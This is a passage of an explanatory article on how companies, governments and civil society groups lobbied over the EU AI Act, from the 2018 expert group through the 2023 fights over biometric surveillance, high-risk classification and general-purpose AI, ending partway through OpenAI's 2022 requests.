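# Lobbying and civil society campaigns around the EU AI Act

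## How the AI Act was made and who tried to shape it, 2018 to 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union law on the development, sale and use of AI systems. It covers all sectors except the military, and its requirements are stricter for riskier uses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021 after three years of preparation, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies, governments, trade unions, consumer bodies and digital rights groups all tried to influence its wording, many of them well before a draft existed.

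The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into four tiers. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personal data. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, had to pass a "conformity assessment" before going on sale. Chatbots fell into a limited-risk tier with transparency duties, and spam filters into a minimal-risk tier with only a voluntary code of conduct. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) cites an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of all systems would count as high-risk. Much of the lobbying concerned which uses belong in the high-risk tier, who checks them, and whether the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, or on the deployer, which uses it in its own work.

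### The steps of an EU law, and where lobbyists enter

An EU law starts with a Commission proposal. For the AI Act, the Commission issued a first policy paper in April 2018 and set up an expert group that June. In February 2020 it published a White Paper, a discussion document with five options for regulation. Before a proposal is issued, lobbyists can sit on expert groups, answer public consultations and ask officials for meetings. Google, Microsoft and Meta privately told the Commission that their corporate principles showed they could carry out "robust self-assessment" of high-risk systems, according to minutes Schyns obtained.

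The European Parliament and the Council, where member governments negotiate and vote, then each settle a position. In Parliament, a rapporteur steers the text and "shadow" rapporteurs negotiate for the other party groups. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. Members (MEPs) filed thousands of amendments to it. Lobbyists supply arguments and wording to MEPs and their staff. One parliamentary assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to approach assistants, because assistants do the drafting. In the Council, national diplomats negotiate behind closed doors, and companies approach both the diplomats and their home ministries. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023.

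Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree the final text in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that Schyns says favours lobbyists with money and good connections. Lobbying continues after adoption. Private standards bodies write the technical instructions for complying with the Act, and providers who follow them are presumed to comply.

Disclosure rules are uneven across these steps. Most organisations must enter the EU Transparency Register before they meet MEPs, but Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, point out that most of the information in it is voluntary, there is little oversight, and it is hard to tell which law a lobby has targeted. Since 2019 MEPs in key positions have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. As of early 2023 this rule applied only to rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, not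 to other MEPs, assistants or Council diplomats, and some of those covered complied only after Schyns contacted them. Records of meetings with commissioners' cabinets (their personal offices) go back to 2014, as LobbyControl notes in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). The public record is therefore thinnest for the Council, where researchers depend on freedom of information requests and leaks. Meeting counts from the later fight over general-purpose AI have the same gaps.

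### The organisations

The most active companies were Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple, all of them American. They also work through associations. DigitalEurope's members include national trade bodies and large technology firms, some of them European, such as SAP. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and DOT Europe represent large internet and technology companies in Brussels, and several of the American firms sit on DOT Europe's board.

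Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, and LobbyControl, in Cologne, research corporate lobbying and campaign against it. They jointly run LobbyFacts, a database that has saved the register's entries every day since 2012. Much of the evidence on who lobbied over the AI Act comes from these two groups. They have a stake in what it shows because they want "firewalls" between industry lobbyists and EU decision-makers. Schyns wrote her report for Corporate Europe Observatory.

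European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of digital rights organisations, and Access Now is an international digital rights group. BEUC and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) are the umbrella bodies for Europe's consumer organisations and trade unions respectively. The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from advanced AI, which received little attention in the Brussels debate of 2018 to 2021.

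### What the technology sector declares

In 2021, technology companies and their associations declared spending €97 million a year on EU lobbying, more than the pharmaceutical, fossil fuel, finance or chemicals industries, according to a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (Euronews, 2021). The two groups put the figure at €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, when it covered 733 registrants (TechCentral.ie, 2025). Ten of those registrants, including Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google and DigitalEurope, accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total (Euronews, 2025).

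These sums cover all lobbying of the EU institutions, including work on privacy, competition and online content, and nobody has published the share that went to the AI Act. Companies fill in the figures themselves, in bands such as €100,000 to €199,999, for the latest year they report. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory think the totals are too low. But after they complained to the register's secretariat in 2025 about suspect entries from all industries, companies added only €2.45 million to their declarations, while reductions and deleted entries removed about €45 million. Company spending can also no longer be compared with lobbying by organisations that call themselves non-commercial, which since September 2021 have declared their whole budget and main funders but no separate figure for lobbying.

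### The expert group and the "red lines"

The European Commission had called for an expert group of up to 30 members, but in June 2018 it appointed 52, from about 500 applicants, to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted four experts in ethics and 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobby associations brought the business total to 26, half the group. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counted 26 business members, though out of 56, and reported from internal documents that the Commission had at first planned for more civil society experts and fewer from companies. ETUC got its seat only when a member union gave one up. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of DigitalEurope and a member herself, called the group "very diverse", and a Commission spokesperson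 pointed to its range of disciplines and its balance of gender and geography.

The group asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger told EUobserver that the chair, former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed. The December 2018 draft called the same uses "critical concerns", and the final guidelines of April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

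Ursula Pachl of BEUC, another member, supported Metzinger's account, telling Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment to them, but she defended the group's work as balanced in a Wired article of May 2019, reposted as the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. The same article quotes a public comment in which a Microsoft lobbyist praised the choice of "concerns" over "red lines". The comment shows that Microsoft liked the change but doesn't establish that the company caused it. Industry did not win every argument. Members refused when Google's representative proposed copying a passage from the company's own ethics guidelines. Klöver and Fanta also report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over a section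 on long-term risks such as superintelligent AI, which was reduced to a footnote.

Floridi was also at the centre of a separate dispute over funding. Schyns writes that nine of the group's academic and civil society members "had funding ties to Big Tech". EUobserver says more cautiously that at least nine were affiliated with institutions that had such ties, among them TU Munich, TU Delft and the Fraunhofer Institute. By that description, the nine could include people who never received any of the money. Two members had closer ties. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles that he published while in the group. Google also paid for the chair that Andrea Renda held at the College of Europe, a graduate school for EU studies, from 2017 to 2020, which covers his whole time in the group.

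Both men said they saw no conflict of interest. Floridi said he worked with "full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Renda said that Google had taken no part in choosing him for the chair and had never interfered in his activities. Their replies do not address an objection that Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, raised with EUobserver. He argued that even if the money changes no one's mind, academics who are critical of the industry are less likely to apply for posts it pays for, so a panel drawn from the field will over-represent views friendlier to the industry. The Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data. Access Now, which also had a seat and pressed for red lines, takes money from technology companies too.

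How much the loss of the red lines mattered depends on how closely the Commission followed the group. The guidelines were not binding. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called them a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject. Two months after the guidelines, the group's second report urged a ban on mass-scale citizen scoring and specific criteria for red lines, which Access Now welcomed. The European Commission describes the group's work on its web page as "central" to its approach and lists the White Paper among the policies that drew on it. But in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had written the White Paper without the group's direct input, and that members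 learned of it from the press. The 2021 proposal took up five of the group's seven ethical requirements and banned social scoring, one of the uses on Metzinger's list. Industry members probably shaped the guidelines, but the deletion of the red lines did not keep prohibitions out of the law.

### What businesses and NGOs asked for in 2020

The White Paper opened a public consultation that ran from 20 February to 14 June 2020. The responses give a broader view than the disputes within one committee, because everyone answered the same questions. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) kept 505 of the 1,216 contributions, after excluding 460 that didn't identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU.

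Respondents rated items from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Tallberg and colleagues averaged six of these ratings to get a concern score and another six to get a stringency score. The concern score covers dangers to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplainable actions, inaccuracy, and difficulty in getting compensation for harm. The stringency score covers the importance of mandatory rules on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. The table gives the number of responses in each group and the averages their statistical model predicts.

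| Group | Responses | Concern about AI | Preferred stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less about AI than the other groups and wanted lighter rules, but even they rated binding requirements above "important". Technology firms scored 4.06 on stringency and other businesses 4.22, a gap that could easily be chance, and the evidence that technology firms were less concerned about AI is weak. The predicted stringency score is 4.4 for a business in a country with the weakest commercial AI sector and 4.1 for one in a country with the strongest, so businesses differ more from the other groups where the industry is larger.

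The scores reflect only what organisations that chose to reply told the Commission in 2020, before general-purpose AI had entered the debate. They also miss much of the dispute, because a company can rate human oversight as very important and still want to certify its own compliance. The written comments differ on this kind of point. CCIA warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation", and DigitalEurope asked the Commission to avoid "burdensome requirements". PICUM, a Brussels NGO that works on the rights of undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted external body to check compliance.

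Digital rights groups also wanted outright bans. Access Now used the consultation to call for an end to applications incompatible with fundamental rights, such as biometric technologies for mass surveillance, which the Reclaim Your Face campaign later targeted. EPIC's *Civil Society Groups Urge EU to Prohibit Certain Red-Line Uses of AI* (2021) records that EDRi and 61 other organisations asked the Commission for red lines in January 2021, taking up a term the expert group had abandoned. They wanted the law to prohibit biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and the use of AI at borders. Three months later the Commission proposed to ban social scoring and some uses of biometric identification, and to class other biometric identification as high-risk. It also classed AI for policing and migration mostly as high-risk, so these systems could go on the market after an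 assessment. More than a hundred NGOs objected that neither the prohibitions nor the high-risk obligations went far enough.

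## Campaigns on face recognition, consumer rights and work, 2020 to 2024

### Reclaim Your Face

Twelve civil society groups launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign in November 2020, five months before the Commission published its proposal. They gathered more than 5,000 signatures within weeks, according to EPIC's *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020). EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021) records that the coalition had over 30 members by late January, more than half of them from outside the EDRi network. EDRi sought out anti-racist, LGBTQI+ and migration groups because it thought surveillance affected marginalised people most.

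The campaign wanted an EU-wide ban on "biometric mass surveillance". Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* defined this as the "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" use of biometric data, such as faces, gait or voices, to identify or profile people in public spaces. A camera that checks every passer-by against a watch list fits this definition because it scans everyone, even if the police are looking for only one suspect. The definition therefore left little room for the exceptions that governments later wanted. The organisers also wanted the ban to cover companies, trial projects and online spaces.

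On 7 January the European Commission (2021) registered the demand as a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition that it must answer if organisers collect one million valid signatures and reach minimum numbers in seven member states. EDRi counted registration as a success in itself, since many politicians had said that the EU had no power to pass such a ban. Organisers collected signatures from 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022, including an extension for the pandemic. Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives a total of 78,092 signatures, less than 8 per cent of the target, with almost 30,000 from Germany.

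The organisers had little money. They declared about €47,000 in funding, nearly all from EDRi, and refused on privacy grounds to buy targeted advertising on social media. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* reports that only six of 90 initiatives had ever reached a million signatures, and that all six used such advertising. EU rules also required the organisers to ask each signatory for either a home address and date of birth or an identity number, which was awkward for a privacy campaign. Missing the target was a smaller setback than it might appear, because a successful initiative obliges the Commission only to meet the organisers and reply, not to propose a law.

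Much of the Reclaim Your Face campaign took place at national and local level, where its 76 member organisations filed complaints with regulators and lobbied against local projects. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search database from photographs on the internet, €20 million in March 2022, and Greece's did the same that July. Both had received complaints from campaign members. Reclaim Your Face also says it influenced Karlsruhe's decision to abandon a camera project and the Serbian and Portuguese governments' decisions to withdraw surveillance bills, but the evidence for this is its own account.

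The campaign also claims some credit for the Commission's proposal. In the 2020 White Paper, the Commission had planned to treat remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance without their active involvement) as high-risk. In April 2021 it proposed to ban the police from using it live in public, with exceptions. The timing fits the claim, but MEPs and the 62 organisations that called for red lines had asked for a ban in the same months, so nobody can isolate the campaign's influence.

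Campaigners met the MEPs in charge of the Act and delivered an open letter from 53 organisations. By May 2022 both rapporteurs had announced their support for a ban, and one of them, Tudorache, promised to table amendments himself. The EU's data protection supervisors had already called for a ban in June 2021. On 14 June 2023 Parliament voted to prohibit live remote biometric identification in public for any purpose and without exceptions.

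### Governments against the full ban

The Council had moved in the opposite direction in December 2022, when member governments agreed a position that widened the exceptions in the Commission's draft. The table compares Parliament's position with the final Act. It draws mainly on two notes that the Council's presidency wrote for national ambassadors, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 17 October 2023) and *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (Council of the European Union, 2024).

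| Use of AI | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public spaces | Ban for all users, no exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions |
| Retrospective identification by police | Ban unless a judge authorises a targeted search over a specific serious crime | High-risk; a judge or administrative authority must authorise it, if necessary up to 48 hours later |
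| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; otherwise high-risk |
| Sorting people by protected traits, using biometric data | Ban, except for approved therapies | Ban for certain traits, with an exception for police |
| Predicting who will commit crimes | Ban covering individuals and groups | Ban only where the prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
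| Untargeted collection of face images for databases | Ban | Ban |

Spain, which held the rotating presidency, negotiated for the governments. In October it suggested that Parliament give up the full ban and most of its other additions, and that the governments in return accept narrower exceptions, including a cut from 32 to 16 in the crimes that could justify live identification. In a further note to ambassadors on 24 November, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023), the presidency cited the "very limited flexibilities of the Member States" to explain why it was restricting the new prohibitions. MEPs were by then considering allowing some live identification in return for other bans, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December 2023.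 An official present recalled that the negotiators reached the prohibitions at six in the morning, after talking all night.

Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) report that recollection in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, published by the journalism group Investigate Europe. They analysed more than 100 documents from the closed meetings of member states' ambassadors and spoke to participants. Unlike the presidency's notes, the minutes identify individual governments, so a government's demand can be compared with the final wording.

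France's main demand was an exemption for national security. Its representative told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later backed this position. A source on Parliament's side told the journalists that the battle over it was "one of the toughest and we lost it". The final Act does not apply to AI used for national security, even when a private company does the work.

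On 24 November 2023, France asked in writing to keep the option to search for people by signs of their religion or politics, such as a badge, when they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the final Act bans using biometric data to infer traits such as a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, but the ban does not cover categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The exception in the presidency's October note was narrower because it required a direct link between the trait and a specific crime or threat.

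France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of crimes, but the number stayed at 16. The final list does include environmental crime and aircraft hijacking, which the October list did not. Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones, and recital 19 of the Act excludes both prisons and border control from the definition of a publicly accessible space. Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia resisted a wider ban on emotion recognition, while Spain, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland defended predictive policing. The French, Greek, Portuguese and Italian governments did not answer the journalists' questions before publication.

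Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police could now "freely" use AI surveillance on protests if they cite national security. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer they interviewed, counters that an exception in the AI Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam cites EU court rulings from 2020 and 2022 that companies doing national security work remain subject to EU law. Both points limit the exemption's legal effect, but people would have to rely on courts after the surveillance had taken place.

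### What the police may do

The ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement. A shop or stadium that wants to identify its visitors must instead follow data protection law and the Act's high-risk rules. Police may use live identification only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and only for one of the three purposes set out in the European Commission's *Recital 33*: searching for certain victims of crime and missing persons, responding to certain threats to life or of a terrorist attack, or finding suspects in the 16 listed crimes. A listed crime qualifies only if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. A draft of November 2023 had required five years.

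Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. Under recital 35, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, police can start at once in an emergency but must apply for authorisation within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person may rest on the system's output alone.

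The Act sets looser rules for retrospective identification, which works on recordings. It has no closed list of crimes for such searches, but police need a link to a criminal offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or the search for a specific missing person. They may apply for authorisation up to 48 hours after the search. The difference could matter a great deal, because a city's cameras record everyone who passes and the police can search the footage later.

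The Act therefore permits biometric mass surveillance as the campaign defines it. It is still stricter than the 2021 proposal, which allowed live identification for twice as many crimes and did not prohibit face scraping, emotion recognition or predictive policing. The scholarly chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits groups such as EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch with an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights during the legislative process. When governments prepared to vote on the deal in early 2024, EDRi warned in *Council to vote on EU AI Act* that rejecting it would not outlaw biometric mass surveillance. Member states can still adopt a full ban, so national campaigns can push for one.

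### Consumer rights

Other groups wanted people to be able to challenge AI systems that had affected them. The Commission's proposal gave such people few rights. As the trilogues began, 150 organisations issued a statement, Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*, calling for redress, limits on police and migration surveillance, and an end to the loopholes they blamed on technology companies.

BEUC made the most detailed demands on redress. BEUC's *AI Act* (2023), a letter to policymakers dated 2 October 2023, called for a right to complain to a national authority and to take that authority to court if it failed to act. BEUC also wanted people to be told when a high-risk system was being used on them, and to receive an explanation of any decision with legal effects. It wanted consumer organisations to be able to sue on behalf of many people at once. It had hoped for a ban on emotion recognition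 aimed at consumers, and asked that the Act at least class it as high-risk. It also wanted rules for all generative AI.

Parliament's text already contained most of these rights, so BEUC was mainly defending them against the Council. Most of them survived in the final Act. The negotiators had agreed on the right to complain by mid-October 2023, and emotion recognition was added to the high-risk list. Article 86 grants a right to an explanation, and Article 26 requires deployers to tell people about high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about them. The text that the European Parliament (2024) adopted in March 2024 also amends the EU directive on collective lawsuits, as BEUC had asked.

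BEUC did not win the right to take an authority to court for failing to act. Member states considered this right unnecessary because national law already provided such remedies. BEUC also lost on automatic high-risk classification, so a provider can now decide that its system is not high-risk. This weakens the rights to notice and explanation that BEUC won, because they apply only to high-risk systems.

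### Workers and trade unions

ETUC doubted that the Act could protect workers at all. In a resolution of 6 December 2022, it acknowledged that the Commission had classed systems for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, but objected that providers could certify their own compliance (ETUC, 2022). Information about a system would go to its user, which at work means the employer. Unions had no right to information or consultation.

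The Commission had based the Act on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows laws for the single market but excludes rules on workers' rights. ETUC feared that employers might still use the Act to challenge national laws on workplace safety or on consulting staff, because the Act aimed to stop member states from restricting the use of AI unless it expressly allowed them to. ETUC asked the legislators to protect those laws and called for a separate directive under Article 153, which covers working conditions.

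The directive would apply to all algorithmic systems that affect workers, whether or not they use AI. Employers would have to assess a system's effects together with unions before introducing it and regularly afterwards. They would also pay for outside experts to advise the workers' side. ETUC wanted to prohibit fully automated decisions about employment and systems that predict whether someone will join a union. Employers could monitor staff with algorithms only if they had a justified interest and a collective agreement allowed it.

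Unions obtained a provision in the final Act that lets member states keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, and allows collective agreements to do the same. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, welcomed both changes but regretted that the duty to inform did not extend to consultation, which appears only in a recital, part of the explanatory text before a law's binding articles. Recital 92, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, preserves employers' existing duties to consult under other laws but adds no new ones.

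The prohibition on emotion recognition at work partly meets another of ETUC's demands. An employer may not use AI to judge from workers' faces or voices whether they are unhappy, but can use it for medical or safety reasons. The presidency's October note gives detecting fatigue and drowsiness as examples. Maggiore and colleagues reported in January 2025 that it was still unclear whether the ban protected job applicants. The Commission had not proposed the separate directive when the Act was adopted, and unions continued to campaign for it.

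### Who decides whether a system is high-risk

The Commission's draft classed every system intended for a use on the high-risk list as high-risk. Companies objected that this was too blunt. Uber told the Commission it was "problematic" that all AI used in employment counted as high-risk without a case-by-case assessment. Snap opposed the classification of biometric categorisation, and Spotify raised concerns about the categories in general, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. In its trilogue recommendations, CCIA Europe (2023) asked lawmakers to keep the Act risk-based and avoid "unnecessary red tape".

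There is a reasonable case for an exemption. A list of uses covers trivial tools as well as consequential ones. For example, a program that removes duplicate job applications is used in recruitment but doesn't assess applicants. Holding it to the same requirements as a system that ranks candidates would impose costs on its provider with little benefit to applicants.

The Council and Parliament both accepted some version of this argument. The Council proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's text classed a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk". Providers who thought their system posed no such risk had to notify an authority, which then had three months to respond. Microsoft supported Parliament's approach but opposed the notification requirement. It argued that authorities lacked the staff to handle notifications,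 and preferred that companies keep their assessments and hand them over on request.

The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a presidency note of 25 September, combined the two positions. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but providers could exempt their own systems by applying three criteria. They would have to document the assessment and register the system, and authorities could carry out random checks and order corrections. Parliament wanted to change the criteria to give providers still more freedom. On this point Parliament, which had backed the campaigners on face recognition, was closer to industry than the governments were.

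In September, 118 organisations, including BEUC, EDRi, Access Now and Corporate Europe Observatory, asked the legislators to restore the original rule. Their statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (Amnesty International, 2023), blamed lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players". The organisations argued that a company subject to the law should not decide whether the law applied to it. They also predicted that countries would interpret "high-risk" differently, that authorities would lack the resources to check the assessments, and that careless developers would gain an advantage over responsible ones.

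Parliament's own lawyers had similar doubts. In a paper of 13 October, they wrote that the compromise "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether a system is high-risk, which appeared to contradict the Act's general aim. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the paper a legal opinion. But in reply to a request by Schmalenberger (2023), *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, Parliament said that its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal "non-paper". The negotiators were free to disregard it, and on 24 October they agreed on the exemption.

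The final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
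- it carries out a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. This safeguard addresses much of the organisations' objection, because most software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers profiles them. But the provider still judges first whether its system profiles people. Providers must document their assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system, and show the assessment to authorities on request. The Commission can add conditions if it has reliable evidence that they are safe, and must remove one if the evidence shows that people need more protection.

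Parliament's three-month check by an authority was dropped. The duty to provide the assessment on request matches what Microsoft had proposed, though Microsoft had not asked for registration. The company's preference prevailed on one point, but this also suited governments that would otherwise have had to staff the checks. In 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into parts to escape the rules, according to the law firm Freshfields. How often providers will use the exemption is still unknown because legislators have since postponed the high-risk obligations, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

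## The contest over general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2024

The high-risk list sorts AI systems by purpose, such as hiring or policing. General-purpose AI, which includes the models behind ChatGPT, has no single purpose. A bank could use one language model both to answer customers' questions and to judge their loan applications, and only the second use is on the list. If the system treats some applicants unfairly, the cause may be the bank's set-up or the data the developer used to train the model. Legislators had to decide whether the developer should also have duties, or only the company that uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

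The Commission's 2021 proposal placed no specific duties on developers of general-purpose models. In Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission said it had seen no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares later attempts to fit such systems into the law with forcing a square peg into a round hole.

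### The Future of Life Institute's case

Less than four months after the proposal, the Future of Life Institute objected to this approach in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). It wanted providers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, not just the purposes they chose to state. It expected future systems to be even more general than GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

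The institute turned this demand into draft articles, first in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) and then in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). Providers of general-purpose systems would have to meet the high-risk requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, check regularly for new risks, give users safety information and register their systems. Before a system went on sale, an outside body would examine its technical documentation and the provider's quality management. A company that adapted the system for a high-risk use would also become a provider, so both companies would have duties.

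The institute's main reason was that a single language model can underlie several hundred applications, so one flaw spreads to all of them. It cited research that had found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, which small companies might discover only after building products on the model. It also borrowed an economic argument from ALLAI, a responsible-AI organisation. If the Act exempted developers, their customers, many of them small European companies, would have to make the systems compliant by themselves, which might be impossible because they had not chosen the training data or the design.

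In October 2022 the Future of Life Institute (2022) and nine other groups, including EDRi, Access Now and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, sent the legislators a joint letter asking that providers and users share responsibility "according to their level of control, resources and capabilities" (quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). The letter gave the institute allies whose main concern was fundamental rights. Support grew in April 2023, when researchers led by the AI Now Institute published a *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023) with more than 50 signatories. They wanted rules for a wide range of products, not just chatbots, and warned that narrow testing methods could become "a superficial checkbox exercise".

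At a roundtable described in *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, participants from companies, NGOs and public agencies generally found the proposed definition of general-purpose AI too broad and vague. They feared that it could criminalise AI development while weakening protection against abuse. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who took part, agreed that the term had meanings the draft did not capture. In October 2022, he and four co-authors proposed a new definition, which the joint letter cited.

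In *FLI Position Paper*, written for the trilogue, Brakel and Uuk (2023) added to the institute's demands. They wanted "know-your-customer" checks, in which a provider would ask business customers how they planned to use a model, check regularly that they were using it that way, and restrict access if it found a risk. Microsoft had already suggested a version of this for sensitive uses. Brakel and Uuk also asked for a new EU agency, an AI Office, that developers would have to notify of planned releases. They wanted the duties to cover all general-purpose systems, not only "foundation models", Parliament's term for broadly trained models on which others build applications. Otherwise, they argued, a provider could avoid the rules by refusing to let other companies build on its model.

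Alongside this lobbying, the Future of Life Institute runs a public website on the Act, which its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* presents as a neutral reference. The site contains the legal text, analyses and a tool for checking whether a system complies. It also offers a fortnightly newsletter (Uuk, 2021, *The AI Act*), which now has more than 40,000 subscribers. The institute calls it the "go-to resource for EU policymakers", but subscriber numbers don't show how many policymakers read it or whether it changed their views. It did make the institute, an interested party, one of the main suppliers of information about the law.

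### The companies' case

Google opposed these duties in public and in private. In April 2022 its vice-president Marian Croak argued at a Politico conference that general models should not have to meet the high-risk rules. Google sponsored the event, where the rapporteur Benifei and the German conservative MEP Axel Voss also spoke. In a paper sent to the Commission on 11 July, the company wrote that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that requirements on data governance, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

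In an open letter to the Czech presidency of the Council that autumn, Microsoft argued that a provider cannot meet requirements designed for a particular use without knowing what its customers will do with a tool. Suitable human oversight, for example, differs between a hospital and a recruitment agency. The Future of Life Institute had conceded part of this point by asking that most requirements apply only "to the fullest extent possible". But Microsoft concluded that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI at all. That does not follow, because a developer can test a model for bias or secure it against attack without knowing every use.

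In September 2022 the US government sided with the companies in an informal non-paper to the Czech presidency. It warned that applying the risk-management rules to all providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". The government wanted the Act to distinguish a system's original maker from organisations that used it for high-risk purposes.

Ten software associations published a letter the same month through BSA, a trade body that Microsoft helped to found. According to Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022), they feared that developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would have to comply whatever the risk. Groups representing smaller companies disagreed over who would benefit from an exemption. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had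 asked some of its members to sign, and that the alliance had advised them not to because an exemption would shift the work of complying onto them. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed the letter. It said that it forms its positions with its member associations and that many European start-ups would face the duties too.

### OpenAI's white paper and its reply

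In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which TIME magazine made public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). The company welcomed the Act and agreed that systems used to make hiring decisions should count as high-risk. But it argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, and asked for four changes.

- The draft exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI argued that this condition rewarded providers for not looking for misuse. It wanted to exempt those that ruled out high-risk uses, assessed misuse periodically and took reasonable measures against it.
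- Parliament's rapporteurs had proposed to class systems as high-risk if they generated text that people could mistake for human writing. OpenAI wanted to drop this and rely on labelling.
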